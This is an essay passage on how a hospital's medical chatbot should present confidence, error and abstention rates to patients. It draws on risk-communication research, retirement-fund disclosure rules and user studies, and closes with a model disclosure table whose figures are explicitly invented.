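The largest of these experiments found only a small effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of an answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots indicated high confidence, such as "85%", and others low confidence, such as "30%". On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap would surely have been wider if people had taken "30%" to mean that the answer was probably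 wrong.

Their interviews with eight users suggest why it was so narrow. Some thought a confidence figure was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

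### Counts, words and a fair comparison

Research on how doctors should explain risks to patients also applies to chatbots. A statement of risk should name the group it applies to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, criticises "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't say whose chance this is, unlike "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes." The guide accepts a percentage if the sentence names the group, so the main problem with "90% accurate" is that it doesn't say what the 90% is a share of.

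Counts have a clearer advantage when readers have to combine figures. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, doctors often misjudge how likely a positive test is to be correct when they work from percentages, but do far better with counts of people. Patients also tend to overlook the second number in "10 out of 100", and may feel that "10 out of 100" differs from "1 out of 10". A notice should therefore give all its counts out of the same total.

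Words alone are too vague. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those that began "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* reports that patients generally understand numbers better than words, but *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that people with weak number skills often misread numbers, so it makes sense to give both. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites evidence that readers interpret the estimate more consistently when the number comes first, as in "90%, very likely". It also warns that "more than X" makes people imagine extreme values, so a patient may read "more than 90%" as 98% or 99%.

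A bad claim for the hospital's chatbot would be:

> More than 90% accurate on medical questions.

A better one, using the earlier example of 1,000 questions, would be:

> In our test, out of every 100 questions from patients, the chatbot answered 57 correctly and 3 wrongly, and gave no answer to 40. Without its 90% threshold, it would have answered 79 correctly and 21 wrongly.

The comparison would mislead if it gave only the error rates among answers, 5% and 21%. A patient might think the threshold improves the answers, when it only removes some of them. For every 100 questions, it withholds 18 wrong answers and 22 correct ones.

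### Beside the answer, in the settings or in a public record

A notice beside each answer reaches people while they are deciding what to do, but it has room for only a sentence or two. Readers will assume that a percentage in the notice describes that particular answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting a model's stated confidence as a probability unless someone has validated it for that task and setting. Until the hospital has done so, it could print one fixed sentence with the overall error rate and the pharmacy's phone number. People soon stop noticing a sentence that never changes, so the hospital should show it with answers about medicines but not with answers about parking.

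The settings page has room for a table, which users can act on immediately if they can choose how cautious the chatbot is. But many people never open the settings, and a hospital that uses one threshold for everybody can't let users change it there.

A public record serves people who never see the chat window, such as the father on the blood thinner, his doctor, a journalist, or another hospital considering the same product. It can hold the full test results for current and earlier versions, which stops a supplier from quietly removing a year of poor results. Refused loan applicants have no such record of a lender's cut-off, and American hospitals are about to lose the federal rule that gave them similar details about clinical software. Few patients would check a public record before taking a tablet, so it can't replace the sentence beside the answer.

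### Retirement plans as a model

Many American employees choose their pension investments from a list of funds. Since 2012, a Department of Labor rule has required employers to give them a chart comparing each fund's average return over one, five and ten years with that of a broad market index. The index generally can't come from the company that runs the fund. The chart must also show each fund's fees as a percentage and in dollars per $1,000 invested. Employees must receive it before they first choose and every year after that.

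The hospital could report each caution setting in the same way. The table uses the earlier 1,000 questions, with invented results for a pharmacist's phone line as the benchmark.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess (no threshold) | 790 | 210 | 0 | 21 |
| Standard (threshold 0.5) | 745 | 105 | 150 | 12 |
| Cautious (threshold 0.9) | 570 | 30 | 400 | 5 |
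| Benchmark: pharmacist's phone line | 900 | 20 | 80 | 2 |

The cautious setting would look very safe without the last row, which shows patients that phoning gets them more answers and fewer errors. The chatbot is therefore worth using mainly when they can't wait on the line. An average waiting time for each row would help them decide.

The requirement to use the same periods for every fund matters because people may compare returns even when the periods differ. In an experiment published in 2010, the economists Choi, Laibson and Madrian asked people to divide $10,000 among four funds that all tracked the same share index. The sensible choice was the fund with the lowest fees, but participants gave a lot of weight to each fund's return since it opened, which covered a different period for each fund. A supplier could mislead readers in the same way by testing its cautious setting on easier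 questions, so every row needs the same questions and markers.

Past results are probably a better guide for chatbots than for funds. An unchanged chatbot should make about as many errors on similar questions next month, whereas a fund that beat the market last year may well not do so again. But a supplier can replace the model overnight, so the table should state which version it covers and should no longer apply once that version changes.

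### Ignored notices, shifted blame and misplaced trust

Many people ignore disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement. Even people who see a disclosure may not act on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a tool that showed which claims in an AI system's answers had evidence behind them. They trusted the system less than they did with an ordinary interface, but relied on it about as much.

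Disclosure can still work if it changes what companies do. Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of food labelling and found that it reduced people's fat intake by about 11%, while manufacturers cut trans fat in their products by about 64%. A developer that has to publish its error rate for patients who write in a second language has a similar reason to lower it, even if few patients look. For this to work, somebody such as a hospital's buyers or a regulator has to compare the figures, and the most important sentence of the disclosure has to appear beside the answer.

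Warnings can also shift blame to the user. If a patient is injured, the company could reply that it had warned them to check with a pharmacist. Disclosure may also make advisers behave worse. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

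The law can require disclosure without accepting it as an excuse. Under the retirement plan rule, employers must still choose and monitor the funds carefully. In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that offering good funds did not excuse an employer for also offering bad ones, even though employees made the final choice. Likewise, Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's error even though another page of its website had the correct information. A notice should also name whoever set the threshold, because a named committee is harder to overlook than a warning that "answers may be wrong". Clatterbuck and colleagues warn of "responsibility gaps", in which nobody answers for the harm an AI system does.

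Good evidence supports the objection that showing confidence encourages over-reliance, including the reduced checking that Villavicencio and colleagues measured. But hiding confidence doesn't prevent over-reliance. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated models on multiple-choice questions even when the models gave no confidence. People also respond to low confidence to some extent. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people followed an AI fact-checker's verdict 62.6% of the time when it was highly certain and 46.5% when it wasn't, though they still followed 35.7% of its wrong verdicts.

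The hospital should therefore leave out reassuring figures such as "95% confident", which a patient may take to mean that someone has checked the answer. It can add "I'm not sure" to an answer once tests on its own questions show that the answers it would mark this way are wrong more often than the rest. A developer also has a reason not to overstate confidence. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer had been right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen a sign of high confidence and 0.41 points among the others.

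### A notice for the hospital's chatbot

The notice also has to address "I don't know" answers, which people dislike. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to rate 18 responses each. Participants were more satisfied with wrong answers than with no answer, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. When the system declined two of the 18 questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with those responses from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it declined four, giving a reason made little difference. A chatbot that declines 40 questions in 100 needs to offer patients something more useful than a reason, such as a phone number.

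Participants did not take a system's declining some questions as a sign that its other answers were more accurate. They were right, since half of the answers were wrong in every version of the experiment. A hospital whose threshold does remove errors will therefore have to tell people that it does.

All the numbers in this model notice are invented.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Who set the threshold | Our medicines safety committee, which includes two patients. The chatbot answers only when it estimates at least a 90% chance of being right. |
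| Why | The committee judged that one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good. You can also phone a pharmacist at any hour. |
| What counts as wrong | Two pharmacists checked every answer. They marked it wrong if it could lead someone to take the wrong medicine or dose, or if it left out an important warning. They counted vague replies as no answer. |
| Who was in the test | We used 2,000 questions about medicines that patients and relatives typed on our website from April to June 2026. Only 40 were about children, so please don't rely on these figures for a child. |
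| Wrong answers | 60 of 1,200 answers were wrong, or 5 in 100. The true figure is probably between 4 and 6 in 100. Six of the wrong answers could have caused serious harm. |
| Questions declined | The chatbot did not answer 800 of the 2,000 questions, or 40 in 100. |
| Worst-served group | When people wrote in a second language, 18 of 120 answers were wrong, or 15 in 100 (probably between 10 and 22). The chatbot declined 180 of their 300 questions, or 60 in 100. Our phone line has interpreters. |
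| Date | We ran this test in September 2026 on version 4. We will repeat it by March 2027, and before any change to the chatbot or the threshold. |
| If you get no answer | Phone the pharmacist on [number], day or night. Please don't keep rewording the question until the chatbot answers. |

The request in the last row is there because some people ask again when a system abstains. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes this among professionals who used an AI system for research on development policy. Most welcomed "I don't know" in important work, but some reworded their questions, and one threatened to use Google instead. If a chatbot's confidence varies with the wording, a patient who tries five versions of a question may get past the threshold by luck.

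The figure for the worst-served group will tend to exaggerate the problem, because when the hospital compares ten groups, the one that comes last has probably had some bad luck. Problems in small groups can also be missed, since 40 questions about children are too few to show whether children fare even worse. The public record should list every group with its number of answers, including groups too small for a reliable rate.

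The hospital could print a shorter version beside each answer about medicines: "In our last test, 5 in 100 answers were wrong. Check with a pharmacist on [number] before you change a medicine. If you are asking for someone else, show them this."

Before publishing either version, the hospital should show it to about 20 patients and ask them how many of 100 answers are likely to be wrong and whom they would call. If several patients answer "40", they have confused wrong answers with missing ones, and the hospital needs to rewrite the notice. Even experts can misread displays of uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), only five of 44 comments on how a tool displayed or explained uncertainty were positive, and one participant asked how the forecast's uncertainty differed from the forecast.
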